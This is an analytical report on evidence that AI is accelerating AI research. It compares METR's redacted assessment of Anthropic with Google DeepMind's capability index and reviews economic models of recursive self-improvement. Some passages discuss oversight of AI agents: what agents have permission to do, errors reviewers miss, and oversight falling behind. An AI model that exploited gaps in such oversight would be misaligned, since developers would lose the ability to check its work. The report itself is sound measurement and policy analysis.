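This is also a reason to doubt that Anthropic has crossed its threshold. The policy refers to aggregate capabilities, and a doubling on well-specified tasks is a doubling in aggregate only if other abilities have kept up. Nobody has a comparable series of measurements for those abilities. Cotra, however, reads METR's assessment as showing that the company has met the condition.

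Models with this limitation could still speed up AI research, because much of that research is engineering with clear goals, such as making code run faster or raising a score. Companies can also set clear goals for more of the research if their models are good at such work. The models could therefore become much more useful to Anthropic's researchers without becoming much better at judgment. Further gains would be limited once well-specified work took up little of anyone's time. Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the following year. Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of the possible bottlenecks, so outsiders can't tell whether METR considered this limit.

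### The redacted evidence

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the assessment. It removed more than half of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Its stated aim was to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". This is plausible, because if a company has found a way to improve its models faster, a detailed explanation of how it knows would be valuable to its competitors.

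This still leaves the public with a ratio that has a wide range and a percentage that has no published basis. Brinsa complains that people got the verdict without the evidence. Mowshowitz is convinced by the verdict but would also have liked fewer redactions, and he endorses journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic to see the full assessment.

METR published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Its agreement also let it disclose whether Anthropic had used its right to redact information and whether the findings depended on what was redacted. METR was free to state its main conclusions, so Anthropic could hide the reasons for them but couldn't change or block them.

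The redacted evidence may also be less conclusive than readers might assume. METR wrote that much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both METR and Anthropic remained significantly uncertain about how to put it together.

How much weight to give the 80% therefore depends on how much one trusts METR's judgment. It deserves some trust because METR took no money for the work, had criticised Anthropic's reports twice, and, according to Mowshowitz, its team hadn't expected to find substantial acceleration. But the team was small, and it spent eleven weeks inside a company where many people believe strongly in the acceleration and interviewed about fifteen of them. Anthropic staff had overestimated Mythos's research contributions in the spring, and people interviewed about what AI made possible could make the same mistake.

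### Who changed their mind

Ryan Greenblatt is the clearest case of a sceptic who revised his view. Writing for Redwood Research in April, he argued that Anthropic's staff greatly overestimated their uplift, and he asked the company to publish the considered views of people like Kaplan, using a precise definition. He had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year as a whole, whereas METR's central figures imply a factor of about 1.67.

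Greenblatt's forecast might still be close. If Anthropic's true ratio is nearer 1.4, the ratio for all developers, and AI caused 80% of that acceleration, then AI multiplies the pace by 1.3, the top of his range. So the difference between his old view and METR's new one is roughly the difference between the results of METR's two ways of choosing models.

The AI Futures Project made the largest public revision. In an update on 10 November, all its authors said that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless there was a substantial deliberate slowdown. Before that, even the author with the earliest forecast had given only a 50% chance of its arriving before 2029. They relied mainly on the estimate that AI was already speeding up research at one company.

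Mowshowitz made only minor changes to his forecasts. He had already concluded from Anthropic's and OpenAI's statements that progress was speeding up, and he was surprised that so many others were surprised. Cotra called METR's assessment the most important update about AI risk in the last couple of years.

These reactions add little new evidence, because nearly all of them are based on the same eleven weeks at the same company. If METR's baseline was too slow or its 80% too high, the new forecasts share the error. Todd's forecast relies less on METR. He extrapolated Anthropic's internal figures for the share of its AI research done by AI, and projected that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and might come close to fully automating it by the end of that year. But this forecast also depends on Anthropic's data, and AI's share of the work can rise steeply while the pace of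 progress changes much less.

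## Google's steady index, and why two companies' records differ

Google DeepMind also tracks its models with an internal index, but its conclusion is nearly the opposite of the one METR reached about Anthropic. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published in October, found "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of the company's AI research and development. Yet in late November the head of the lab called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains. The two companies measured different things over different periods, which explains much of the gap between their records, but probably not all.

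### A straight line since late 2024

The General Capability Index (GCI) combines 123 models and 92 benchmarks. Since late 2024 it has risen in a straight line, by about 1.2 points a year. The unit is arbitrary, so this rate can't be meaningfully compared with the 14 points a year that the best reasoning models gain on Epoch AI's index. The ratio of recent pace to earlier pace can be compared, at least in principle. METR puts that ratio at about 1.9 for Anthropic, while the GCI's straight line implies a ratio of 1.

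"End-to-end" means the whole process, from an idea to a finished model. Google's other main finding is that AI is automating some parts of the work while people remain involved. The two findings are consistent, because an experiment may still wait a week for chips no matter how quickly AI writes its code.

Google's record is good evidence against a long-running doubling of its pace, but weak evidence against a smaller or more recent speed-up. If Google's pace had doubled in October 2025, when Anthropic's trend bent, a model finished a year later would score about 1.2 points above the old line, equal to a full year's progress at the old pace. Google could hardly have overlooked that. A doubling that began in July 2026 would have added only 0.3 points by October, and a 20% speed-up lasting the whole year only 0.24. Gains that small would be hard to detect, because a single model can easily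 land a few months' progress above or below the trend line.

### Why Argon scored above the line

Argon scored above the trend line, which Google attributes to more computing power and organisational investment. The first model of a real acceleration would also score above the old trend, so Google's finding depends on whether it has identified the cause correctly. Google's explanation is a judgment that can't be confirmed from the index, like METR's figure of 80% for AI's share at Anthropic.

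It has some outside support. Before Gemini 4 came out, the chip and AI research firm SemiAnalysis wrote in *gemini is cooked but gcp is cooking* that DeepMind was no longer a frontier lab. The firm blamed departures from the reinforcement-learning teams and poor allocation of compute, which the Gemini team had been competing for with Google's cloud business. If those were the problems, fixing them would produce a one-time recovery even if AI was not speeding up the research.

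SemiAnalysis also put Google's chances of returning to the state of the art at zero, which was badly wrong. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) gave Argon 53 points on the firm's Intelligence Index on 30 September, level with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. SemiAnalysis' diagnosis may still be correct, even though its forecast was not. Argon also uses a lot of computing power when it answers, writing an average of 62,000 tokens (word fragments) per task, compared with 27,000 for GPT-6 Astra.

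The long wait for Argon made the jump look larger. It was Google's first model above the smaller, cheaper Flash class in more than seven months, and it scored 23 points more than the last one, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. But it scored only 12 points more than Gemini 3.8 Flash, which Google had released four weeks earlier. At the start of September, Google's gain since Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was 11 points in about six months, or less than two a month. Argon raised that measured pace by more than half, to about three points a month by the end of September.

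### Kavukcuoglu's interview

Koray Kavukcuoglu, who leads Google DeepMind, announced the general release of Gemini 4 Argon on 13 October (Kavukcuoglu, 2026, *Gemini 4 Argon*). In an interview that appeared on 29 November, he said that recursive self-improvement had contributed both to the lab's recent progress and to its faster launch schedule, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). Google had released four Gemini 4 models between 13 October and 18 November.

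The run of releases is weak evidence of faster research, partly because Google was already releasing models quickly. *Gemini 3.8 Flash & 3.8 Flash Cyber Benchmarks Explained*, a guide by the software vendor Vellum, lists three Flash models released about three weeks apart, on 21 July, 13 August and 2 September. The Gemini 4 models came about 12 days apart, but the average gap was 16 days if counted from 30 September, by which time selected users had Argon.

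What counts as a release also matters. Google shipped two versions of Gemini 3.8 Flash from the same underlying model, one for everybody and one for vetted security specialists. A company can also develop several models in parallel for most of a year and then launch them within weeks of one another. AI may well have helped Google prepare the four launches, since agents are good at testing and debugging. That would shorten the time between finishing a model and releasing it, but it wouldn't make the next model better.

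### Can both statements be true?

Kavukcuoglu's statement and Google's own finding that AI is automating some components can both be true. The simplest reason is that he seems to have used "recursive self-improvement" loosely. The News International explains the term as AI systems helping scientists to design, train, debug and improve their successors. AISI would call that AI R&D automation, because people still do much of the work. In that sense, his statement is close to Google's finding.

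AI can also be a major factor in progress without making progress faster. In an invented example, Google's researchers could raise the GCI by 0.10 points a month without AI in 2024, but only by 0.07 in 2026 because the easy improvements are gone. AI adds 0.03 in 2026, so the index still rises by 0.10 a month, and the head of the lab could fairly call AI's 30% share of the gain major. This is the continuity claim that AI helps just enough to offset the growing difficulty of research. If it holds at Google, the index's growth would have slowed without AI.

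The dates are of limited help. About seven weeks passed between Argon's general release and the interview, during which the GCI would rise by less than 0.2 points at its usual pace. Doubling that pace would have added only about another 0.2. Google must also have been well into developing the later Gemini 4 models when it wrote the October report.

A better argument from timing rests on the lag between research and finished models. The News International reports that code changes with about 75% AI involvement (presumably at least 75%) rose from 44% of all changes in April to 91% in September. Much of the research behind Argon must have been done before that rise ended. If heavy use of AI does speed up research, the effect would show more in models finished in November or later. Kavukcuoglu may have been describing months that the October index barely covered.

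But if he meant that AI had already made Google's models improve faster than before, the two statements conflict for any period they both cover. In that case, the October finding deserves more weight because it is based on a defined index and a trend line, while his claim in the reported interview is based on the release schedule and his own judgment.

### The two records side by side

| | Google | Anthropic |
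|---|---|---|
| Index | GCI | AECI, a version of the public ECI |
| Earlier period | A single line from late 2024 | March 2024 to October 2025 |
| Recent pace ÷ earlier pace | About 1 | About 1.9 |
| Newest models in the result | Argon, released that month | Models not yet released |
| Share of code written by AI | Over 75% of new code | Over 80% of merged code |
| Explanation offered | For Argon's score: compute and organisation | For the faster pace: mostly AI |
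| Who did the assessment | Google | METR, subject to Anthropic's redactions |

The choice of models and dates explains much of the gap between 1 and 1.9. On the public index, which leaves out unreleased models, Anthropic's ratio is about 1.7. Changing the baseline lowers it further, because METR's baseline begins in March 2024, while Google's line begins after the industry had started to speed up.

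If Anthropic's baseline also begins in late 2024, the ratio of its recent pace to its earlier pace falls to roughly 1.4 to 1.5. Claude 3.6 Sonnet, from October 2024, scored 133 on the AECI. Counting back from Claude Fable 5's score of 162.5 at Anthropic's recent rate of 22 points a year puts Claude Sonnet 4.5 at about 147 in September 2025. The earlier pace is then about 15 points a year instead of 13. This calculation mixes Anthropic's index with the public one, so the ratio's second digit is unreliable. But using similar dates and only released models seems to remove roughly half of the difference between the companies.

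Google's trend also matches the industry's, which has risen steadily on the public index since September 2024. Anthropic is the exception, so its change in slope is harder to explain than Google's straight line.

### Catching up

The two companies' records may differ partly because both had fallen behind, but at different times. Suppose the industry's best models gain ten points a year. One company stays five points behind them through the first year, gaining ten points, then catches up in the second, gaining 15. Its ratio of second-year to first-year gains is 1.5. Another company is level with the leaders at the start and end of the second year but falls behind in between. It gains ten points in both years, so its ratio is 1. The ratios differ even though neither company changed how fast the best models improve.

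Anthropic was behind on the public index before Mythos, so some of its recent gains were catching up. SemiAnalysis calls Gemini 3 Pro, from late 2025, Google's peak, so Google's slump and its recovery with Argon both fall within the past year and largely cancel out. Catching up is easier than leading because a company that is behind already knows that a better model is possible and can often guess how its competitors built it. But that can explain only the gains that brought Anthropic level with its competitors. Claude Fable 5 then set the record on the public index, and Anthropic's unreleased models appear to have gone further, when the company had no competitor ahead of it to copy.

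### What else could bend one line and not the other

The indexes may cover different abilities. METR limits its estimate for Anthropic to well-specified tasks. If the rate of progress doubled on those tasks and stayed the same on everything else, an index would show a ratio of 2 if it contained only those tasks, 1.5 if they had half the weight, and 1.2 if they had a fifth. We can't tell which case applies from the number of benchmarks in the GCI, since 92 programming tests would be narrower than ten tests of ten different abilities. The scales could also differ in a way that straightens one curve and bends the other, which is Lewis's objection to all such indexes.

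The companies' use of AI in coding looks too similar to explain the gap. If the pace of progress depended only on the share of code AI writes, 75% and 80% should give almost the same ratio. The amount of a project that agents can carry out on their own matters more. People still steered or contributed to 88% of Google's code changes, and Anthropic hasn't published an equivalent figure. If Anthropic's agents work far more independently, the acceleration reading can explain why the two records differ, because AI would have started speeding up research at Anthropic before it did at Google.

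Some of Google's human involvement may be deliberate, too. Kavukcuoglu said that Google would maintain human oversight to limit the risks of increasingly capable systems. A company that reads what its agents produce will move more slowly than one that doesn't, even if both have the same models. Its index would then reflect a safety decision as well as what AI can do.

The explanations differ most on compute. Google says it took more compute and organisational investment to get Argon above its trend, while METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain Anthropic's acceleration. If both are right, Anthropic improved its methods faster than Google did, and no choice of baseline would remove that difference. That wouldn't show that AI found the better methods.

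### Incentives and outside checks

Google published its finding of no acceleration in a safety report, as part of an assessment of the risks from automated AI research. Such a finding makes Argon easier to release. The head of a lab that many people had written off, by contrast, has good reason to say in an interview that its AI is helping to build the next generation. He had also replaced Demis Hassabis as the lab's leader, according to SemiAnalysis, so an account of faster progress reflects well on him.

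Anthropic's incentives also conflict. Acceleration impresses investors and supports the company's warnings about AI. But it brings Anthropic closer to a threshold in its own safety policy, and in August the company's public wording sounded more reassuring than its private estimate. Since both companies have reasons to exaggerate acceleration and reasons to play it down, their interests are a poor guide to which record is wrong, if either is.

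The two companies differ more clearly in outside checking. METR examined Anthropic's record from inside the company, although Anthropic redacted much of the evidence. Google's report has sections on independent external testing for chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation, but its assessment of AI research has no such section. Readers of the GCI result have to rely on Google's choice of models, benchmarks and trend line. METR's wide range of estimates for Anthropic shows how much such choices can matter.

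### Measurements that would make the records comparable

AISI says governments need better evidence than this because faster AI research could outpace their ability to measure new capabilities, assess the risks, and develop and test safeguards. If AI does more of the work, each generation of models also has more influence over the next. In its primer, AISI therefore asks what evidence would help governments and the public keep track of these changes, and what developers could do.

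Without revealing any secrets, Google could publish GCI scores for the released Claude models, and Anthropic could publish AECI scores for the Gemini models, as Kaplan already has for several of OpenAI's. If Anthropic's trend also bends upward on Google's index, the two companies really have progressed differently; if it is straight, the bend comes from Anthropic's index. Both companies would have to use the same starting date and date all models the same way, either by completion or by release.

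This would show whether the pace differs, but not why. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, propose metrics for that purpose. Several of them address the explanations that Google and Anthropic give:

- **How researchers spend their time.** If AI has taken over coding and experiments, people should be spending more of the week choosing problems and checking results. Software that tracks working time would be more reliable than memory.
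- **How the company divides its compute.** This would separate a larger final training run from a larger budget for experiments, or from compute that runs AI agents doing research.
- **The number of researchers.** Faster progress with the same staff is better evidence of AI's contribution than faster progress after a hiring spree.
- **The capital share of research spending.** This is the part that goes to equipment and computing instead of people. If a company spends $6 billion on compute and $2 billion on researchers, the share is 75%. If compute then doubles to $12 billion, it is 86%.

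None of these metrics is enough alone. In the last example, the capital share rises by the same amount whether the extra $6 billion pays for AI researchers or for one enormous training run, and only a breakdown of how compute was used would distinguish the two. Chan and colleagues therefore recommend using the metrics together, so that each makes up for weaknesses in the others. Their proposed metrics also include staff surveys, tests of AI on research tasks and randomised comparisons of people and AI. They consider headcount, compute and capital share relatively straightforward for companies to track, and randomised comparisons much more work.

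Chan and colleagues' metrics also cover oversight, including how often AI takes part in high-stakes decisions, what its agents have permission to do, and how many errors reviewers later find they missed. These metrics could help compare Google and Anthropic by showing whether one is faster partly because it checks less. But Chan and colleagues worry mainly that the need for oversight could grow faster than the amount people provide. They also want companies to record whether AI speeds up safety research as much as capabilities research.

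Outsiders can give every company's models the same research problem. InnovationEval, which Owen describes, asks a model to discover a new training method and compares the gains with those from a recent paper the model has never seen. In the published round, the paper's method had a model teach itself from its own earlier mistakes. The best attempts by recent frontier models achieved 15% of that method's gains, despite using thousands of dollars' worth of computing time. A test like this scores all models on the same scale, but it covers only those that companies make available. It also measures what AI discovers by itself, whereas researchers at Google and Anthropic work alongside it.

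The most informative records are commercially sensitive, so Chan and colleagues suggest that governments set up confidential reporting, possibly with industry-wide totals. Such totals would protect each company's secrets but hide the difference between Google's and Anthropic's records. Ratios of 1 and 1.9 average to 1.45, which describes neither company. Chan and colleagues also suggest sharing some metrics only with outside auditors or key government officials, which would work better here. An auditor with access to both companies could measure them against the same baseline and report the results separately.

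## Economic models linking faster researchers to faster AI progress

Google's and Anthropic's indexes track how fast models improve, while staff surveys and code counts give rough figures for how much faster researchers work. Economic models connect the two. In these models, AI progress speeds up by only 15–20% when researchers work 1.6 times as fast, and doubling the pace of progress requires them to work several times as fast. It is harder to say whether faster progress can sustain itself, because each improvement tends to take more work than the one before.

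### From researcher uplift to the pace of progress

Finding better methods takes both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. Kwa cites Ryan Greenblatt's suggestion for how the two combine:

speed-up of AI research = (speed-up of researchers)^0.55 × (growth in compute)^0.45

With compute held fixed, only the researchers' part matters. If U is researcher uplift and a is how many times faster algorithmic progress becomes, then

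a = U^0.55

A fourfold uplift makes algorithmic progress about 2.1 times as fast. Cotra treats labour and compute as equally important, which gives an exponent of 0.5 and a speed-up of exactly 2 for the same uplift.

Models also improve because companies train them with more compute, and faster researchers don't add any chips. If better algorithms supplied a share s of past gains, measured on a logarithmic scale, then

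pace of capability progress = 1 + s × (a − 1)

This simplified formula is for illustration and isn't part of Greenblatt's or Kwa's work. It leaves out data and any delay between a discovery and a finished model. It matches Cotra's figures when s is between one half and two thirds. Anthropic's illustration of its threshold also uses a share of one half.

| Researcher uplift (U) | Origin of the figure | Algorithmic progress (a) | Overall pace if s = 1/2 | Overall pace if s = 2/3 |
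|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 | Greenblatt's estimate for Mythos | 1.3 | 1.15 | 1.2 |
| 2.8 | Kwa's formula for code output | 1.8 | 1.4 | 1.5 |
| 4 | Anthropic's March 2026 poll | 2.1 | 1.6 | 1.8 |
| 12 | Anthropic staff's informal reports, November 2026 | 3.9 | 2.5 | 2.9 |

A researcher with an uplift of 1.6 does eight days' work in five and would notice the difference. But on an index that gains 14 points a year, progress that is 15–20% faster adds only two or three points after a year. That is less than the width of Epoch AI's 90% interval for a single model, GPT-5.5 Pro, which is about six points. Researchers can therefore be right that AI helps them a great deal even if the trend line looks almost straight.

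An uplift of 12 should be easy to see. It implies a pace near the top of the 1.3 to 3 range that METR considers plausible for Anthropic. Either the staff overestimate their uplift, or research has become harder and offset part of the gain.

### What a doubled pace implies about researchers

Cotra works backwards from METR's finding that Anthropic's pace has roughly doubled. If better algorithms explain the whole increase, they must be improving more than twice as fast as before, because compute is growing no faster. She estimates that this requires a speed-up of 2.5 to 3 times, then widens the range to 2 to 3 because the size of the acceleration and AI's share of it are uncertain. If labour and compute are equally important, the uplift is the square of this speed-up, or 4 to 9 times.

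That range would be enough to double the pace at the start. After several months at that pace, researchers would have used up more of the easy ideas, so Cotra raises her estimate to about 10. She calls this very uncertain.

Kwa had given a much lower figure in July, guessing that AI research would run twice as fast once uplift reached about 3.5. The two estimates differ mainly because Kwa's is for doubling the speed of research, while Cotra's is for doubling the pace of capability progress. Doubling research speed means a is 2, which Greenblatt's exponent converts to an uplift of 3.52. Cotra's target requires a to be 2.5 or 3, which would take an uplift of 5.3 to 7.4 with the same exponent. Her allowance for harder research accounts for most of the remaining gap.

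Kwa expected an uplift of 3.5 to meet Anthropic's threshold for dramatic acceleration. But the July version of the policy refers to aggregate capabilities, which would improve only 1.5 to 1.7 times as fast with that uplift. In Anthropic's illustration, where compute still grows threefold a year, algorithms would have to improve three times as fast to meet the threshold, which would require an uplift of about 7.

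Cotra's inference also depends heavily on METR's uncertain estimate. METR's central figures imply that AI alone multiplied the pace by about 1.67, from which the two formulas give an uplift of 3.5 to 4.7 before allowing for research getting harder. If the true speed-up is 1.3, at the bottom of METR's range, the uplift is only about 2. If it is 3, the uplift is between 6 and 9. Buck Shlegeris, head of Redwood Research, starts from a similar AI-driven speed-up of about 70% but arrives at an uplift of perhaps 10 (quoted in Häggström, 2026, *Crunch time is now more than ever*). An estimate that high requires research to have become considerably harder within a year.

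### Why a faster pace is hard to maintain

The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found that in many industries, research effort has risen while each unit of effort has produced less progress. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) cites this finding in arguing that AI progress can speed up in calendar time even while each improvement takes more work, as long as the amount of work grows fast enough.

The speed required depends on the return to research, which is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, July 2026) puts this return at roughly 1, because algorithmic efficiency, the staff of leading companies and the supply of chips have each about tripled every year.

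If the return is 1, research effort must grow ninefold a year for algorithms to improve twice as fast, which is also ninefold a year. Hiring and new chips increase effort threefold a year, so AI has to provide another factor of three every year. If all of that comes from faster researchers, Greenblatt's exponent implies that uplift must grow about sevenfold a year. A company that starts with an uplift of 3.5 would need an uplift of about 26 a year later to keep its algorithms improving at that rate.

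If uplift stayed at 3.5, the acceleration would fade. Algorithms would end up about twice as efficient as they would have been without AI, a lead of seven or eight months, and would then improve at their old rate. A lasting increase in the rate of progress requires uplift to keep growing.

The figures reported by Anthropic's staff rose from 1.5 in August 2025 to 12 in November 2026, or about fivefold a year. This is roughly the growth that a sustained acceleration needs, though the surveys aren't strictly comparable. At this rate, Cotra's increase from 4–9 to 10 allows for at most about half a year of harder research, which is consistent with the "several months" she mentions.

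Companies also keep buying chips. Kwa calculates that tripling compute each year raises research input about 1.6-fold a year, even if AI gives no help. If compute grew eightfold in two years while uplift reached 3.5, research input would be 5.1 times as large. Some of this increase only offsets research getting harder, but because compute is also growing, AI doesn't have to supply all the growth.

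### Whether compute limits the speed-up

In Greenblatt's formula, faster researchers can make up for any shortage of compute, although at a declining rate. In practice there may be a limit, because someone who thinks a hundred times as fast still has to wait for experiments to finish. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments and other training that didn't directly produce a released model. Two of them had earlier tried to measure how well labour can replace compute in AI research, but their results were inconclusive.

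Suppose, for illustration, that labour and compute substitute for each other poorly, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5. The formula for algorithmic progress becomes

a = 1 ÷ (0.55/U + 0.45)

An uplift of 1.6 now gives 1.26 instead of 1.30, a difference too small to measure. But an uplift of 12 gives only 2.0 instead of 3.9, and even infinitely fast researchers couldn't raise the result above 2.2. Evidence from the years of small uplift therefore does almost nothing to show which formula is right, even though the two give very different forecasts for large uplift.

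METR's finding begins to distinguish between them. Under the more restrictive formula, multiplying Anthropic's pace by 1.67 would require an AI uplift of about 11 if s is two thirds, and would be impossible if s is one half. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, draws a similar conclusion without the numbers. He thinks the finding counts against the most extreme view, that extra research labour hardly helps unless compute speeds up too. He still finds more moderate limits plausible, such as one that caps progress at several times today's pace.

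Forethought, the research organisation where Davidson works, interviewed researchers for *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* They thought compute for experiments would probably be a bottleneck even if AI supplied abundant research labour. AI could still get more out of the same chips by designing better experiments, running them at a smaller scale, or choosing improvements that don't need large tests. The interviews suggested that progress might become between 2 and 20 times as fast.

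A different limit comes from the compute used for training. Some algorithms help only at large scale, so inventing them faster is of little use until a company can train larger models. Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme version:

capability = (the smaller of A and T) × T

Suppose A is algorithmic efficiency, T is training compute, and capability is 10,000 when both are 100. In this model, raising A to 1,000 does not increase capability until T rises too. The model is not meant to be literally true, but the evidence cited for it is that pretraining algorithms have improved about 2.5-fold a year at the scale of the largest models and only 1.5-fold at small scale. If the pattern holds, the supply of chips limits AI-driven research more than the formula for a suggests. But the pattern may have arisen simply because companies were building larger models every year and looked for methods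 that suited them.

### When progress would feed itself

Cunningham and colleagues ask when AI would produce a self-sustaining acceleration, meaning that AI progress keeps speeding up even if the number of researchers and the amount of compute stop growing. Full automation of research wouldn't guarantee this. If the difficulty of making discoveries grows faster than AI's ability to make them, progress could still slow at a company whose researchers were all AIs.

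They start from a 1995 model by the economist Charles Jones, in which the rate of discovery depends on research labour and on how much people have already discovered. Past discoveries can help by providing tools, or hurt by using up the easy ideas. The economists then add a loop through AI, in which better algorithms make AI more capable and more capable AI finds better algorithms. Progress feeds itself if

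direct effect + (effect of capability on discovery × effect of algorithms on capability) > 1

Each effect is an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1%. The direct effect is how much existing algorithms change the rate of discovery. In an invented example, the direct effect is 0.3, the effect of capability on discovery is 0.5, and the effect of algorithms on capability is 0.8. The total is 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.7, so progress would slow down without more people or chips. If the effect of capability on discovery doubled to 1.0, the total would be 1.1 and progress would accelerate even without them.

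To compare the condition with data, the economists rewrite it in terms of the ECI. Their estimates imply that tripling algorithmic efficiency adds about seven ECI points. If the return to research is 1, the next tripling takes three times as much research effort. The loop therefore sustains itself only if a seven-point gain triples research effort, an increase of roughly 15% per point.

The economists estimate that AI's uplift to engineers grew by about 9% for each point that models gained. This assumes that uplift rose from 1 (no help) to 4 over the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, it was unclear whether AI helped engineers at all, and Anthropic's staff reported an uplift of 4 in March 2026. At 9% per point, seven points would less than double effort, so the loop was too weak to sustain itself over this period. The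 economists think it is getting stronger.

This calculation is very rough, and small changes in the inputs can reverse the answer:

- **Uplift is not research effort.** Labour is only one part of the effort. Greenblatt's exponent reduces the 9% to about 5%.
- **Staff probably overstate their uplift.** With Greenblatt's estimate of 1.55 instead of 4, uplift grew by less than 3% per point and research effort by about 1.5%.
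- **Algorithms may be improving faster.** The threefold annual gain is an estimate for pretraining from 2024. The paper also lists a newer estimate of tenfold for all stages of training together, which would raise the return to research to about 2.1 and lower the threshold from 15% to about 7%.

A 9% gain per point would pass the lower threshold, but a 5% gain would not. In a July note for METR, two of the paper's authors call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. They are least certain about how better models affect the rate of algorithmic progress.

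A loop can also pass the threshold and then weaken, which the paper calls a growth spurt. Suppose a training run has two parts that each cost $50 million, and AI can help improve only one. If AI cuts the cost of that part tenfold, the total falls from $100 million to $55 million. Another tenfold cut saves only $4.5 million more. Some algorithms also have a natural ceiling. For example, code that already uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast.

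The acceleration could also be limited to the abilities that AI research uses, since the loop requires no others, and progress in the rest of the economy could lag far behind. In a separate, slower loop, better models bring in revenue that pays for more chips and data. This second loop can keep progress accelerating even if the research loop is too weak to do so by itself.

### Naam's case that the loop is too weak

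Naam uses the economists' model but is more pessimistic, estimating that the feedback loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. He accepts that AI is already superhuman at some narrow tasks. But he argues that progress takes more and more resources, that real research is harder than the benchmarks suggest, and that large reported gains from AI become much smaller by the time they reach finished models.

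The table of uplifts supports his point about impressive figures, since a twelvefold uplift yields a pace less than three times as fast. His range of 5 to 10 is reasonable for the data available in September. Greenblatt's lower uplift estimate leaves the loop about 5.5 times too weak if uplift counts directly as research effort, and about 10 times too weak if it doesn't.

Naam also argues that OpenAI's data show how weak the loop is, and his later essay on OpenAI's internal time horizon points to the same conclusion. OpenAI also reports that the share of its research compute used to run coding models internally rose 100-fold over the six months to July 2026, which could support either side. Cunningham and colleagues take this as a sign that AI has become much more valuable to researchers. But if a company uses far more AI labour and its models improve no faster, the return on that labour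 must be low. The share may also have started close to zero, in which case a 100-fold increase need not have added much to total research effort.

Naam's premise that there was no sign of acceleration is now the weakest part of his case. It was a fair reading of the public index in September, at least for the period after the 2024 break, but less than six weeks later METR reported that Anthropic's pace had roughly doubled. Google's steady index and the public records for the industry as a whole still fit the premise.

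His conclusion could hold without the premise, because AI can speed up progress considerably even if the loop can't sustain the gain, as the example of a fixed uplift shows. But METR's finding changes the estimate. If Cotra is right that uplift at Anthropic is now 10, and all of it came in the year to October 2026, when the company's best models gained about 22 points on the public index, then uplift grew by 11% per point and research effort by about 6%. With a threshold of 15%, the loop is then too weak by a factor of about 2.5, rather than 5 to 10. With the lower threshold of 7%, it is only slightly too weak.

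Davidson reaches a similar position by examining each stage of the loop. Higher capability has produced much more research labour than he expected. The extra labour has raised total research effort slightly more than he expected, and the extra effort has improved models slightly more than he expected. He argues that even people who doubt that AI caused the acceleration can't dismiss it, because faster progress without much extra effort would mean that research effort improves models more than people thought. This wouldn't follow if hiring or compute for experiments had also sped up. He considers an intelligence explosion more likely than he did before, but says it "could still go either way".

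### Lambert's "lossy self-improvement"

Lambert argues that recursive self-improvement depends on three conditions: models must be able to keep improving themselves, each generation must bring a larger improvement than the last, and the process must not lose efficiency. He expects AI to become central to building AI, but expects friction to prevent all three conditions from holding, and calls the result "lossy self-improvement". He does not quantify the feedback loop.

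One source of friction is that AI can automate only narrow kinds of research. Agents are good at improving a single score, such as a model's loss on a test set, but a better score doesn't always make a model more useful. The best researchers make many ideas work together without making the model worse in other ways. Lambert estimates that over 90% of the difficulty of post-training, the stages after pretraining, is in getting the last 1–3% of performance.

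He also expects diminishing returns from running more agents in parallel, because they repeat one another's work. As with Cotra's team of ten, extra agents add less than an equal increase in a researcher's speed, so measuring uplift by the number of agents or the compute they use exaggerates it. In *Where I stand on RSI*, Lambert (2026) warns against mistaking the output of thousands of agents for recursive self-improvement. More agents can bring a large short-term gain, but he doubts that companies can keep devoting the same share of their growing compute to internal research.

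His remaining bottleneck is resources and politics, which AI can do little to speed up. For example, Cunningham and colleagues cite a count of at least 20 American data-centre projects that developers cancelled in the first three months of 2026 because of local opposition.

Lambert and Cotra disagree about how much AI speeds up researchers. Lambert thinks AI will soon make them ten times as fast at designing and testing experiments, but not at forming hypotheses or building intuition, and he considers people's understanding the main bottleneck. He summarises a podcast interview in which the AI researcher John Schulman expected a tenfold uplift in about two years and another researcher, Charlie O'Neill, expected it in five to ten. Less than two months after Lambert's essay, Cotra inferred that Anthropic's staff had probably already reached a tenfold uplift.

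METR's finding is evidence against Lambert's claim that automatable research is too narrow to speed up progress much. Linch (2026), in *AI is already massively speeding up AI research*, infers from it that AI research must resemble mathematics, where problems are well defined, more than running a business, which takes all-round ability. But METR measured the doubling on well-specified tasks, exactly the kind on which Lambert would expect narrow research to produce gains. He also allowed for a year or more of rapid progress. He rules out a loop that keeps getting stronger, and one year of faster progress can't show whether he is right about that. He says a fundamental breakthrough that required imagination would change his mind.

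### Cotra's one-year extrapolation

Cotra takes the opposite view of what happens next. In a passage that Häggström quotes, she reasons that about a year's worth of progress took AI from a modest effect on the pace to roughly doubling it. At the new speed, the same amount of progress takes six months, so the pace should double again within that time. The next doubling would take three months and the one after it six weeks. The intervals add up to 12 months:

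6 + 3 + 1.5 + 0.75 + … = 12

The extrapolation implies infinite capabilities within a year. Cotra calls it naive and expects progress to hit a limit on software efficiency, but she thinks that limit is very far away. She writes that the calculation, taken at face value, leads to extreme superintelligence within a year.

The prediction that the pace becomes infinite at a fixed date depends on the assumption that each doubling of the pace takes the same amount of progress. If each doubling takes twice as much progress as the last, the intervals between doublings stay at six months. The pace still doubles twice a year, but it never becomes infinite. If each doubling takes three times as much progress as the last, the intervals lengthen to 9 and then 13.5 months. Observing a single doubling isn't enough to tell which pattern applies.

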